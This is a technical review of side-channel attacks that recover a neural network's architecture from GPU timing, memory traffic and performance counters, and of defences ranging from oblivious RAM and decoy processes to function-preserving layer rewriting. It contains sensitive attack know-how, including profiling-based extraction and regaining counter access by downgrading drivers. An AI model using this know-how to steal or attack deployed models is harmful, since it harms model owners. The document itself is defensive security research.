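# Obfuscating neural network execution to hide a model's architecture from side-channel observers

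## What a co-located observer can learn about a running network

Obfuscation of neural network execution is a group of defences that hide a network's architecture by changing how it runs on a graphics processor (GPU) or other accelerator, without changing what it computes. The architecture is the number, type, size and connections of the network's layers, as distinct from its weights, the numbers set during training. It can leak through a side channel, meaning the measurable effects of a computation rather than its inputs and outputs. For each layer, these effects include how long it takes, how much data it moves to and from memory, and what share of that data is already in the cache. An attacker who measures them while the network runs can often work out the layers. On shared hardware, the attacker is a co-located observer, whose own program runs on the same accelerator or machine as the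 victim's network.

### Why an architecture is worth hiding

A company may have to run long experiments to find a good architecture, and a rival who recovers it can train a copy without repeating them. *NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) names this cloning as one of two motives for the theft. Side channels also reduce the computation needed for the theft. An attacker who can only query a model and study its answers faces a long search. *DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which this search took 40 GPU-days for a seven-layer network, even though the number and types of layers were already known.

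The other motive for learning a network's architecture is to fool the network. An adversarial input is, for example, an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Such inputs are easiest to find when the attacker knows the network's internals. An attacker who doesn't know them trains a substitute model and hopes that whatever fools it also fools the victim. Hu and colleagues tested how much a stolen architecture improves the odds. Their victim was ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and they tried to make it assign 1,000 images from ten classes to wrong classes of the attacker's choosing, using four substitutes together each time. The attack succeeded in 75.9% of cases when the substitutes had the recovered architecture, compared with 14.6% to 25.5% when they came from other families of networks.

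Larger members of the ResNet family reached 43% without any stolen trace, so learning only the family helps an attacker considerably. Hu and colleagues picked four sets of layer sizes at random from those that fitted the measurements, none of them the true one, and still reached 75.9%. A defence that scrambles layer sizes but leaves the order and type of the layers readable would probably do little against this use.

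### From layers to kernels

A programmer describes a network as a graph of layers in a framework such as PyTorch. The framework or a compiler rearranges that graph for speed, and a library then launches one or more kernels for each layer. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, with its work spread over many small processors. Each processor has its own cache (L1), and they all share a larger cache (L2) and the main memory (DRAM). Kernels normally wait in a first-in, first-out queue, so they run in a fixed order (Kim, Lim and colleagues, *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, 2026). Hu and colleagues observed that even when a network branched, the GPU finished one branch before it began the next.

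Layers do not map one-to-one onto kernels. NVIDIA's cuDNN library has seven ways to compute a convolution and picks one at run time, according to *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the DeepSniffer work. One convolution can become more than ten kernels, and a typical network can become anywhere from 65 to 1,500. Compilers reduce the number of kernels through operator fusion, which merges several operations, such as a convolution and the rescaling after it, into one kernel.

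Kernels differ in ways that follow from their arithmetic. A convolution slides small filters over a feature map, the grid of intermediate values that one layer passes to the next. It uses each value many times, so it computes a lot for every byte it fetches. A ReLU layer sets negative values to zero. It touches each value once, writes as much as it reads, and misses the cache more than 98% of the time. Pooling shrinks the map, so it writes less than it reads. An addition layer reads two maps and writes one, and it also misses the cache more than 98% of the time. Concatenation, which joins maps end to end, misses more than half the time.

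Different types of layer can produce similar measurements. Batch normalisation, which rescales values, writes as much data as it reads, as ReLU does, so the two look much alike. When Hu and colleagues classified each kernel by its own measurements alone, they got about 30% of them wrong, and more than half in deeper networks. The attack succeeded by also considering each kernel's neighbours, which make an uncertain kernel much easier to identify because network designers follow common patterns. They repeat blocks of convolution, normalisation and ReLU, and they seldom put a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, straight after a convolution.

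### The standard attack

DeepSniffer turned these regularities into a procedure that later work has largely kept. Using separate hardware of the same kind as the victim's, the attacker generates thousands of random networks (8,500 in DeepSniffer), runs each one, and records its trace. The trace lists, for each kernel in order, its duration, the volumes of data it read and wrote, and the ratio of its input to its output. Because the attacker built the networks, the attacker knows the correct list of layers for every trace.

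The attacker then uses the labelled traces to train a sequence model borrowed from speech recognition. An LSTM, a recurrent network that carries memory along the sequence, assigns each kernel a probability for each layer type. A decoder then searches for the most probable layer sequence overall and merges runs of kernels that belong to one layer, as a speech recogniser merges short slices of sound into one letter. During the attack, the attacker records the victim's trace and runs the trained predictor on it.

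An attacker who has recovered the ordered list of layers can infer their connections from the order alone if the network is a simple chain. If the network has branches, DeepSniffer also needs memory addresses. When a layer reads an address that an earlier layer wrote, the attacker infers that the two are connected.

Layer sizes come last. Because ReLU finds almost nothing in the cache, the volume it reads from memory nearly equals the size of its input, and that size carries over to the layers on either side. The first convolution of ResNet-18 produces 64 channels of 112 × 112 values, 802,816 in all; DeepSniffer's estimate was 803,008. The total does not settle the shape, since 256 channels of 56 × 56 values give the same number. The attacker narrows the choice with the rule that ties a convolution's output to its input:

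output height = ⌊(input height + 2 × padding − kernel size) / stride⌋ + 1

Kernel size is the width of the filter, padding is the border of zeros around the map, and stride is the step by which the filter moves. Hu and colleagues assumed square maps and a stride of 1, tried filter widths of 1, 3, 5 and so on, and kept the combinations that fitted. Li, He and colleagues (2021) automated this step in the attack they used to test *NeurObfuscator*, the first defence built purely from software changes to the network's execution. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on about 50,000 traces of single convolutions to predict the input and output channel counts directly.

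*Leaky DNN*, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues published in the same year as DeepSniffer, is closer to the co-located case. When several programs share a GPU by taking turns, each gets a short slice of time. Each switch between programs carries a performance penalty, and the penalty to the spy's program varies with what the victim has just run. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes an attack in which the victim and spy are in different virtual machines, and the spy reads these penalties from the GPU's performance counters, hardware registers that tally events such as cache hits. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), the attack recovers the types and order of the layers, as well as hyperparameters. Li and colleagues note that this attack also relies on an LSTM trained on many profiled networks.

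An attacker who only wants to recognise a known design needs less information. *InferNet* (2023) identified the family and variant of networks, including large language models, from summary statistics of their kernels, without using the kernels' order.

### Measuring the error

The literature scores a recovered layer sequence by its layer error rate:

LER = ED(P, T) / |T|

The LER is ED(P, T)/|T|, where P is the predicted layer sequence, T is the true one, and |T| is the length of T. ED is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. For example, one ResNet block has seven layers: convolution, normalisation, ReLU, convolution, normalisation, addition, ReLU. If the predictor inserts a false ReLU before the addition, as DeepSniffer did on ResNet-34, one deletion corrects it and the LER is 1/7, or 0.14. If the predictor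 returns all seven layers in the right order but adds ten false ones among them, the LER is 10/7, or 1.43. An LER of zero means perfect recovery, and there is no upper limit because a prediction can contain any number of false layers.

On unprotected networks, DeepSniffer's layer prediction error rate (LER) was 0.017 for VGG-19, a plain chain of layers, 0.040 for ResNet-34, and 0.144 for the far more complex NASNet-Large. Hu and colleagues found that adding random noise to the measurements raised the LER only modestly. Much of this accuracy comes from using context. A predictor that judged each kernel alone had an LER of 0.18 on simple chains and 0.5 on complex networks, compared with 0.065 and 0.104 for the context-aware predictor.

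For layer sizes the measure is the dimension error rate. If a convolution truly has c input and j output channels and the attacker recovers c′ and j′, then

DER = |c′ − c| / c + |j′ − j| / j

In the best-known example from Li and colleagues, an attacker reads a disguised layer with 64 input and 128 output channels as one with 207 and 93. The DER is the sum of the relative errors in the two counts, which are 143/64 = 2.234 for input and 35/128 = 0.273 for output, giving 2.51, as published. Nearly all of the error is in the input channels. Underestimating a count can add at most 1 to the DER, while overestimating it can add any amount, so a defence can raise the DER more by making a layer look too large than by making it look too small.

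### Three levels of leakage

Li and colleagues sorted attackers by what they can measure, and later tests of defences often use the same division. The weakest attacker knows only how long each operation takes, from timing or electromagnetic emissions. A stronger one also knows how much data each operation reads from and writes to DRAM. The strongest can also read the cache counters for L1 and L2 traffic, utilisation and hit rates.

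To see what each level reveals without any defence, Li and colleagues generated 6,000 random networks for 32 × 32 pixel images (the CIFAR-10 format) and 6,000 for 224 × 224 pixel images (the ImageNet format). They held back a fifth of each set for validation. For each level, they trained five sequence predictors of different sizes and four random forests. The ranges below run from the best of these to the worst.

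| What the attacker measures | LER, CIFAR-10 format | LER, ImageNet format | DER, CIFAR-10 format | DER, ImageNet format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency only | 0.077–0.126 | 0.178–0.303 | 0.462–0.467 | 0.159–0.160 |
| Latency and memory traffic | 0.023–0.100 | 0.027–0.044 | 0.059–0.060 | 0.040–0.041 |
| Latency, memory traffic and cache counters | 0.000–0.013 | 0.000–0.004 | 0.014 | 0.023 |

An observer who can read cache counters can recover the architecture almost perfectly. Timing alone reveals most of the layer sequence but leaves considerable doubt about sizes. The networks for the two image formats ran on different GPUs, a GTX 1660 and an RTX 3090, so the gap between their results reflects the hardware as well as the image size.

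These figures make the weaker attackers look better than they are, because the test networks were random ones from the same generator that supplied the training data. When Li and colleagues tested three standard ImageNet networks (VGG-19, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2), the predictors without cache counters struggled even with no defence in place and were dropped from that test, so an LER of 0.03 on the validation set did not guarantee accuracy on a real design. These LERs are also not directly comparable with DeepSniffer's. DeepSniffer's predictor has to identify every normalisation and ReLU layer, whereas Li and colleagues label only convolutions, fully connected layers, max-pooling and the final softmax, because their compiler normally fuses the other layers into these.

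### What access the attacker needs

The accuracy of these attacks depends on measurements that few observers could make in the field. DeepSniffer assumes an attacker who has the device in hand and either taps the memory bus and the PCIe link between processor and GPU or picks up electromagnetic emissions. Hu and colleagues emulated a probe with the performance counters of an NVIDIA K40 rather than attaching one. Li and colleagues took their traces from NVIDIA's own profiler, Nsight Compute. They say a real spy would get noisier data, but they chose clean traces to represent the strongest attack. Ahmadi and colleagues assume an attacker with system privileges on the victim's GPU.

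*Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane, Qian and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2018) showed that a spy program on a shared GPU could use performance counters to infer what a victim was running. A GPU can keep more than 200 such counters, according to Dark Reading's *New Side-Channel Attacks Target Graphics Processing Units*, and at the time any user-level program could read them. In response, NVIDIA restricted access to administrators by default, starting with driver versions 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows, according to its *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* page.

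An administrator can reopen the GPU's performance counters to all users with one setting. *How To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non Admin Users*, a help page from the cloud provider Crusoe, gives the steps for an H100, a data-centre GPU. From driver R610 onwards, Linux administrators can also grant access to individual users or groups, and can let a developer profile at the level of a program's own context without opening the whole device.

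*Leaky DNN* avoided the restriction by downgrading the driver. Li and colleagues accept this downgrade in their threat model and describe the attacker as a normal user without system privileges. But replacing a driver usually requires administrator privileges, so the assumption is most plausible where each tenant administers its own virtual machine and the host allows an old driver inside it. On an up-to-date, well-maintained machine, an ordinary user cannot read the full set of cache counters.

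Other signals remain available to an observer. *NVBleed* (Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) reported that NVLink, the connection between NVIDIA GPUs in one machine, leaks information through timing and through counters that are still accessible, even across virtual machines in a cloud. Kim and colleagues used a spy program that needs no counters. It repeatedly launches a kernel that does nothing for 2.5 milliseconds, slightly longer than the maximum time slice of roughly 2 milliseconds on the GPUs they tested. The GPU has to interrupt the kernel to give the victim a turn, which delays the kernel by the length of that turn. A classifier used the pattern of delays to identify which of 20 known networks the victim was training, with an average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 94.4% over three generations of GPU. The score fell as low as 50% when the number of other programs on the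 GPU kept changing. Choosing from 20 known networks during a long training run is also much easier than working out an unknown design layer by layer from a single inference.

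## Before 2021: dummy memory traffic, noise and oblivious memory

The first defences tried to make an observer's measurements less useful without changing the network itself. Several came from older work on protecting encryption keys and other secrets. Most dealt with memory traffic. The addresses that the network accesses reveal how its layers connect, and the amount of data it moves helps to reveal their types and sizes. A defence can hide the addresses but not the amount of data, or the reverse.

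### Oblivious RAM

Encrypting memory contents does not hide the addresses, so an observer can still match reads to earlier writes. DeepSniffer does this to trace a network's branches. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) is a cryptographic technique that makes the sequence of addresses look the same whatever the program is doing.

Path ORAM, a widely used version, arranges memory as a binary tree in which each node holds a few encrypted blocks of data. Each block is assigned to a random leaf and stored somewhere on the path from the root to that leaf. The processor keeps a private record of these assignments. To read or write a block, the processor looks up its leaf, fetches every block on the path, and reads or changes the one it needs. It then assigns that block to a new random leaf, re-encrypts the whole path and writes it back. The observer sees a series of random paths and cannot tell whether an access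 was a read or a write, or whether two accesses used the same block.

This is also why ORAM is slow. With a million leaves, a path has about 20 levels, so each access becomes at least 20 reads and 20 writes. Other schemes have less overhead, but Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava note in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that even the best ORAM protocols need at least log N accesses on average for each original one, where N is the number of addresses.

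Ahmadi and colleagues, citing an earlier system for hiding memory traces called GhostRider, say that oblivious RAM (ORAM) increases latency roughly tenfold. Hu and colleagues say it can use up to ten times the memory bandwidth, and they rule it out for GPUs, whose speed depends heavily on bandwidth. Neither group ran a neural network under ORAM, so tenfold is a rough estimate.

Despite this overhead, ORAM does not hide the number of memory accesses, and a large convolution makes far more of them than a small one. Each kernel's duration and total traffic would therefore still vary with the layer. In Li and colleagues' tests without protection, most of the layer sequence could be recovered from timing alone, so an attacker who retrained on ORAM traces could probably still learn a good deal. Preventing this would require padding the kernels to similar durations, which would add more overhead.

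### Shuffling memory at the layer boundaries

Liu and colleagues looked for a defence with less overhead. They designed it against an attack that Hua, Zhang and Suh published in 2018, in which the observer sees the address and time of every memory access, and whether it is a read or a write.

That attack starts by finding where each layer ends. A layer writes its output to memory and the next layer reads it back, so the first read of a freshly written address marks a boundary. The attacker then counts the addresses written between two boundaries, which gives the size of the layer's output, and the weights read, which gives the size of its filters. These sizes have to satisfy equations such as

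output size = (output width)² × output channels

filter size = (filter width)² × input channels × output channels

Few whole numbers satisfy all the equations. On four small networks of four to eight layers, Liu and colleagues found that the attack left between one and eight possible structures. An attacker can train them all and keep the most accurate.

The main part of the defence is an oblivious shuffle, which moves data around without revealing where it went. In the simplest version, the processor reads a stretch of memory in address order into private storage on the chip, then writes the data back in address order, encrypted and with the contents rearranged. The observer sees the same reads and writes for every rearrangement. Liu and colleagues use a more efficient method, the Melbourne shuffle, which needs private storage for only about √N items at a time. After the shuffle, the processor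 reads each value with one ordinary access. Reading N values once therefore takes work proportional to N, compared with at least N log N under ORAM.

They reduce overhead further by shuffling only the addresses in use around each layer boundary. The shuffling starts at a random moment before the boundary, so the observer knows the boundary lies within the shuffled window but not where.

Two cheaper measures support the shuffle. When the network is compiled, the defender scatters all its data across memory, so that inputs, outputs and weights no longer sit in separate, consecutive ranges. This adds no accesses at run time, but on its own it would not hide the boundaries, because a read after a write shows up at any address. The processor also makes dummy accesses inside each window until it has read and written every shuffled address once. The attacker's exact counts then become upper limits:

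input size + filter size ≤ reads observed

output size ≤ writes observed

The table gives the extra memory accesses with all three measures in place, for windows of 64 to 512 addresses.

| Network | Possible structures without defence | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 4 | 4.4% | 11.4% | 12.1% | 35.2% |
| 5 layers | 6 | 9.3% | 26.4% | 38.0% | 87.6% |
| 7 layers | 1 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 9.4% | 17.2% |
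| 8 layers | 8 | 1.8% | 3.1% | 6.8% | 17.4% |
| Average | | 4.5% | 11.2% | 16.6% | 39.3% |

Liu and colleagues tested the defence against an adaptive attacker, which few of the early proposals did. Their attacker knows which measures are in place, can tell a shuffle from ordinary traffic, and tries every position for the boundary inside each window. The number of candidate structures rose by a large factor each time the window doubled, and tended to grow exponentially with network depth. With all three measures, the number was many orders of magnitude higher than with any other combination.

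But this result assumes an attacker who solves exact equations. A window of 512 accesses is small compared with a real layer. The first convolution of ResNet-18 produces 802,816 values, so an uncertainty of 512 at each end changes the estimate of its size by little more than 0.1%. DeepSniffer works with size estimates that are often about 2% off, so this extra error would barely affect it. The overhead also falls for larger layers because the shuffled part is a smaller share of the whole. The attacker can still count the layers, since there is one shuffle per boundary and the attacker can recognise shuffles.

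The overhead is uncertain too. Liu and colleagues generated their traces with a simulator that stores each value at its own address, and counted accesses instead of measuring time. GPUs fetch data in larger units and cache some of it, so the percentages may not apply to them.

### Adding random noise

A defender can also mix fake reads and writes into the traffic instead of using cryptography. Hu and colleagues estimated how well this would work by adding random errors to the read and write volumes in their validation traces. DeepSniffer's average LER on these networks was about 0.08 both without noise and with errors of up to 5%, 0.09 with errors of up to 10%, and 0.16 with errors of up to 30%. On a network of 50 layers, the highest noise level would raise the number of mistakes from about four to about eight. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that a defence is safe only when the LER is close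 to 1 or higher.

This is partly because the read-to-write ratios of many layers differ by much more than 30%. A ReLU layer reads as much as it writes, a ratio of 1. A pooling layer that replaces each 2 × 2 square with one value reads four times as much as it writes. If both volumes can be wrong by up to 30%, the ratio for ReLU lies between 0.54 and 1.86 and the ratio for pooling between 2.15 and 7.43, so the two ranges don't overlap. Noise does cause some confusion, because an addition layer, with a true ratio of 2, can look like either of them.

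The sequence model resolves much of that confusion by using the neighbouring kernels, as it does on clean traces. Random errors affect each kernel separately, so they rarely combine to suggest another plausible network, and the true sequence usually remains the most probable one. The test also left the kernels' durations unchanged, which gave the model more information.

The noise test favored the defender in one way, because Hu and colleagues had trained the predictor on clean traces. An attacker who knew about the noise could add the same noise to the training data or average it out over repeated runs.

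The test was too narrow to rule out dummy traffic altogether, because a defender need not add traffic at random. For example, extra reads could make every ReLU look like an addition. The attacker would then make the same error each time, so the surrounding layers would do less to expose it. Hu and colleagues suggested instead faking the reads after writes that reveal how layers connect, but they did not test this. Both approaches use memory bandwidth, and many of the kernels a defender would want to disguise, such as ReLU and addition, mostly move data.

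### Changing the GPU

Other researchers proposed changes to the GPU itself. *GPUGuard* (2019) addresses contention, the slowdown when two programs compete for the same cache or arithmetic unit. An attacker can time their own program and infer from the delays what another program is doing. GPUGuard uses a decision tree to detect suspicious contention and then separates the programs involved. According to the dissertation *Security of Graphics Processing Units (GPUs) in Heterogeneous Systems*, the system can isolate programs at different levels of the hardware, so they can still share the parts that are safe to share.

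In tests, the detector found all the target contention, with a false positive rate of 8.5%. Isolation slowed programs by 8% to 23% while it was active and did not slow them otherwise. Even with isolation active, the system was 69% to 96% faster than making the programs take turns on the GPU.

*GPUGuard* describes its false positive rate of 8.5% as small, while Li and colleagues call it high and the method impractical, without giving a measurement of their own. Whether the rate is acceptable depends on how the alarms are used. If one in every thousand checks involves a real attack, there are about 85 false alarms for each true one, which makes an alarm nearly worthless as evidence against a customer. But GPUGuard isolates programs rather than shutting them down. If false alarms are spread evenly, a slowdown of at most 23% in 8.5% of cases averages about 2%, which many operators could accept.

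A more serious weakness is that GPUGuard only looks for programs that compete while running side by side. An attacker who reads performance counters or probes the memory bus may cause little contention to detect. Making programs take turns on the GPU doesn't solve the problem either, since the attack in *Leaky DNN* and the spy program built by Kim and colleagues both get their information from the way a GPU switches between programs.

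Li and colleagues also cite work that redesigned the circuits handling a GPU's memory requests to protect encryption keys. GPU threads run in groups of 32, and when several threads in a group ask for nearby data, the hardware merges their requests into one. The program runs faster when fewer requests remain after merging. In some encryption programs, the memory addresses depend on the key, so an attacker can time 100,000 to a million encryptions and check guesses for each byte of the key against the timings.

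The redesign makes the merging unpredictable. It randomly varies how close together two addresses must be for the hardware to combine them, so the same addresses no longer always produce the same number of requests. It also adds a second set of the registers that track data on its way from memory. All the GPU's processors share this set, so requests from different processors can be merged too. The designers reported that, on a simulated GPU, the protections made the attack up to 1,433 times harder and encryption up to 7% faster.

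This protection would probably do much less for a neural network. The timing attack on a key relies on a faint correlation across a huge number of runs, which a little randomness can hide. The differences between layers are large enough to see in a single trace, as the noise test showed. Li and colleagues object that hardware defences greatly reduce performance and don't protect devices already in use. The performance objection applies to ORAM but not to this redesign. The objection about existing devices applies to both, and also to GPUGuard if, as the dissertation implies, it needs changes to the chip.

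### Decoys and extra layers

Software defences avoid that problem, and Hong, Davinroy and colleagues had already tried two of them in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks...* (2018). Their attacker shares a machine with the victim and monitors the processor's cache for calls to functions in TensorFlow, a framework for building neural networks. The attacker repeatedly removes a function's code from the cache, then times how long it takes to load again. A fast load means the victim has just used the function. Because these functions run on the main processor, the method can also expose a network whose arithmetic runs on a GPU. On ResNet-50, the attacker's counts of convolutions, ReLUs and other operations were off by a total of 2.9 on average.

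Their more effective defence was a decoy, a second process that trains a tiny network while the real one runs. The observer can see that a function was called but not which process called it. A decoy with a single convolution raised the total error to 1,282, and a slightly larger one raised it to 2,211. Running time rose from 17.9 seconds to between 23.8 and 26.3 seconds, an increase of 33% to 47%.

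The totals overstate the protection, because a decoy disturbs only the counts of operations it performs. With the single-convolution decoy, the attacker counted 369 convolutions instead of 53, but still counted 47 ReLUs when the true number was 49. Hong and colleagues had found that the ReLU count was the most useful clue for telling 13 common networks apart. Adding a ReLU to the decoy raised that count to 394, but the counts of pooling and fully connected layers stayed accurate throughout. Hong and colleagues suggested varying the decoy over time, but they tested it only against the original attack.

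They also changed the network itself, by inserting layers that keep the shape of the data and by splitting ResNet's branching paths into separate ones, chosen at random as the network runs. Splitting the paths in 3 of ResNet-50's 16 blocks raised the error from 2.9 to 29 and the running time by 34%, which is poor protection for the added time compared with the decoy. An inserted layer can also alter the values of its input even when it preserves the shape, in which case the network has to be retrained or loses accuracy.

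Li and colleagues later described their own tool as the first purely software defence, although both of these methods came earlier and need no special hardware. There was still no way to change the computation without changing the answer. Hu and colleagues had also suggested a customised compiler, which would make the victim's kernels differ from those the attacker had trained on. In 2021 Li and colleagues combined the two approaches on existing GPUs, rewriting a network's layers without changing its output and altering how the compiler turned those layers into kernels.

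## 2021: rewriting layers without changing the output

The layer rewriting in NeurObfuscator uses function-preserving transformations, which change a network's layers but leave its output the same for every input. If f is the original network with weights θ, and g is the rewritten one with weights θ′, the requirement is

f(x; θ) = g(x; θ′) for every input x

The GPU runs g, so even an attacker who reads the trace perfectly recovers the architecture of g.

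Researchers first developed these transformations to save training time. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) copied a trained network into a wider or deeper one that computed the same function, then continued training it. *Network Morphism* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to larger filters and whole groups of layers. Researchers then used it in architecture search, in which a program tries many designs, because each new design could start from a trained parent. Li and colleagues took most of their transformations from one such search method, *EENA* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2019).

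When Wei and colleagues grow a network, they make as many of the new weights as possible non-zero to help later training. Nobody will train a defender's disguised network further, so its new weights can all be zeros or exact copies. But the defender needs the output to match exactly, and so has to leave out the noise that some methods for growing networks add. Chen and colleagues add a little noise to copied weights so that the copies can learn different things, and Zhu and colleagues increase some weights by up to 5% for the same reason.

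### Widening a layer

Widening gives a layer more output channels, or more units if it is fully connected. One way is to copy existing units and divide each one's outgoing weight among the copies. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂)

y = 2h₁ + 6h₂

For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the hidden units are h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 4, so y = 10 + 24 = 34. Now add a third unit, h₃, with the same incoming weights as h₂, so that it also equals 4. If both units kept the outgoing weight of 6, the output would rise to 58. Splitting the weight into 3 and 3 restores it:

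y = 2 × 5 + 3 × 4 + 3 × 4 = 34

This works for any input because h₂ and h₃ are always equal, so 3h₂ + 3h₃ = 6h₂. With the largest noise that Zhu and colleagues allow, both 3s would become 3.15 and the output would be 35.2.

Chen and colleagues give the general rule. Let g(j) be the original unit that unit j of the wider layer copies, and let n be the number of units that share that original, including the original itself. If W is the matrix of weights into the layer and V the matrix of weights out of it, the new matrices are

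W′[k, j] = W[k, g(j)]

V′[j, h] = V[g(j), h] / n

The same rule applies to whole channels in a convolution. Li and colleagues allow fractional widening, so a layer with 64 output channels can grow by a quarter to 80. Sixteen of the original channels then appear twice, and the next layer halves its weights for those 32 inputs. Memory traffic rises by roughly a quarter for both layers.

Li and colleagues tested this on two convolutions from VGG-19, the first with 3 input and 64 output channels and the second with 64 and 128. Widening the first by a quarter produced a DER of 1.20 on the second and increased latency by 4%. An attacker who read the widened network correctly would find 80 input channels in the second convolution instead of 64, which is a DER of only 0.25. So most of the error came from the predictor's mistakes on the altered layer, and an attacker who retrained the predictor on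 widened layers might remove much of it.

*ObfuNAS* (Zhou, Ren and Xu, 2022) fills the extra channels differently, setting their incoming weights to zero and choosing their outgoing weights at random. This preserves the network's output only if the channels still hold zero after any bias, normalisation and activation. A sigmoid, for example, turns 0 into 0.5, which the random weights would then pass on. Setting the outgoing weights to zero avoids this problem, whatever the channels contain. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (Painter, 2024) adds channels in identical pairs with opposite outgoing weights, so that each pair cancels out. An ordinary convolution kernel performs the same operations whatever the weights are, so all these versions should produce similar traces.

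Widening also affects other parts of the network that use the same channels. Each copied channel needs a copy of its batch-normalisation settings, or it will no longer match the original. When two maps are concatenated, extra channels in the first shift the position of every channel in the second. A ResNet adds two maps of equal size, so widening only one of them makes the addition impossible. Painter solves this by subtracting one channel of each added pair from the other before the addition, restoring the map's original width.

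### Larger filters and added zeros

Kernel widening surrounds each filter with a border of zeros. A 3 × 3 filter becomes 5 × 5, and the input gets one more row or column of padding on each side. The output size depends on the difference between the padded input's size and the filter's, so it stays the same when both grow by 2 in each dimension. The output values don't change either, because the added filter weights are all zero.

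Zhu and colleagues had dropped kernel widening because it did not help them find better networks. Li and colleagues brought it back because it changes the trace completely, especially when a 1 × 1 filter becomes 3 × 3. But the GPU still multiplies by the added zeros, so widening a filter from 1 × 1 to 3 × 3 takes nine times as many multiplications, and widening it from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 takes 2.8 times as many. Li and colleagues found this too slow in most cases. The exception was the first VGG-19 convolution, where a 5 × 5 filter gave a DER of 0.88 on the second layer for 5% more latency. The first layer has only three input channels and does about one forty-third as many multiplications per output position as the second, so enlarging its filters adds little to the total.

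Dummy addition adds a map of zeros to a layer's output one or more times. The compiler normally merges each addition into the kernel before it, so the attacker sees the same number of kernels but more memory traffic in one of them. On the first VGG-19 convolution, two dummy additions gave a DER of 0.42 and increased latency by 4%. They had no effect on the second convolution, which used the Winograd method, a faster way to compute convolutions that takes more than one kernel. The additions came after the last of these kernels and did not change the measurements that revealed the layer's size.

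A compiler could also remove redundant computations that the defender added on purpose. TVM, the compiler that Li and colleagues use, can calculate constant expressions in advance and merge expressions that give the same result. TVM lets the user choose which of these optimizations to apply, so the defender has to check what remains after compilation.

### Splitting a layer into branches

Branching replaces one convolution with several smaller ones. There are two ways to divide the work.

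A defender can split the output channels. For a layer with 64 input and 128 output channels, this gives two convolutions with 64 inputs and 64 outputs each. Both read the whole input, and the network then concatenates their results:

W ∗ X = concat(U ∗ X, V ∗ X)

Here ∗ stands for convolution, and U and V are the two halves of the original filters W. The output is the same because each output channel depends only on its own filters. The activation can come before or after the concatenation because it is applied to each value separately.

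Li and colleagues also split the input channels, which the search method they drew on did not do. The input X divides into slices A and B with 32 channels each, and each half of the layer computes a partial result for all 128 output channels. The network then adds the two:

W ∗ X = U ∗ A + V ∗ B

In the earlier example, y = 2h₁ + 6h₂ is already such a sum, so one branch could compute 2h₁ = 10 and the other 6h₂ = 24. The activation must be applied after the branches are added. If the partial results are 3 and −5, applying ReLU to their sum gives 0, but applying it to each before adding gives 3 + 0 = 3. Changing the order of additions can also change the last digits of the result, because computers round as they add, so the output is guaranteed to be identical only in exact arithmetic.

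Splitting a convolution by output or input channels adds convolutions to the trace and makes each one look smaller than the original. If the output channels are split in two, each new kernel reads the full input and half the weights, then writes half the output. Splitting the input channels in two halves the input and weights each kernel reads, but each kernel still writes a full-size output. Li and colleagues used two or four equal parts, though unequal parts would also work.

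*Path-Level Network Transformation for Efficient Architecture Search* (2018) uses a form of branching that takes more computation. When the branches end in an addition, it replaces a convolution with several full copies of itself and merges their outputs so that the result stays the same. This is useful in a search because the copies can later develop into different layers, but two copies take twice the computation. The two halves in Li and colleagues' version together do no more multiplications than the original layer.

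### Inserting an identity layer

Deepening adds a layer that returns its input unchanged. For a fully connected layer, its weights form an identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a convolution with k × k filters, where k is odd, the weight at row a and column b of the filter from input channel d to output channel m is

U[a, b, d, m] = 1 if a = b = (k + 1)/2 and d = m

U[a, b, d, m] = 0 otherwise

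Row and column numbers start at 1, so the single 1 sits at the centre of the filter. With a stride of 1 and enough padding to keep the map's size, each output value equals the input value at the same position in the same channel.

Li and colleagues' paper has the 0 and the 1 in this formula reversed. Taken literally, a 1 × 1 layer would then replace each channel with the sum of all the others, turning three channels with values 2, 5 and 1 into 6, 3 and 7. This looks like a printing error, because the text describes an identity layer. The formula is also the right way round in the earlier paper by Zhu and colleagues and in the later ones by Zhou and colleagues and by Ahmadi and colleagues.

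The attacker sees an extra convolution in the trace. Li and colleagues prefer 1 × 1 filters for it because larger filters would add many more multiplications by zero.

### Activations and batch normalisation

An inserted layer usually comes with its own activation, so the network applies the activation twice where it used to apply it once. The output stays the same only if the second application has no effect:

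φ(φ(v)) = φ(v)

Functions with this property are called idempotent. ReLU is idempotent because the first pass leaves no negative values to set to zero. Wei and colleagues note that sigmoid and tanh are not idempotent.

Swish and GELU, two smooth alternatives to ReLU, also change a value again when applied a second time. Swish multiplies x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns 2 into 1.762 on the first pass and 1.503 on the second. GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, which turns 2 into 1.954 and then 1.905. An identity layer followed by either function therefore alters the values that pass through it, and the changes carry into later layers.

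Zhou and colleagues met this problem with AlphaNet, a family of image classifiers that use swish. Their remedy is a look-alike function for the inserted layers, which they call fake swish:

t = 1 + e⁻ˣ

fake swish(x) = x × t / t

The result is x, but the GPU still has to compute an exponential, an addition and a division, as it does for real swish. Earlier work had shown that an attacker can identify an activation function by comparing its running time with those of known functions. Zhou and colleagues argue that such an attacker would mistake the fake swish for the real one, but they did not measure the running times of the two. Their argument also depends on the compiler not simplifying t / t to 1, which would remove the extra computation. The same trick should be possible for GELU, which also multiplies x by a factor that depends on x.

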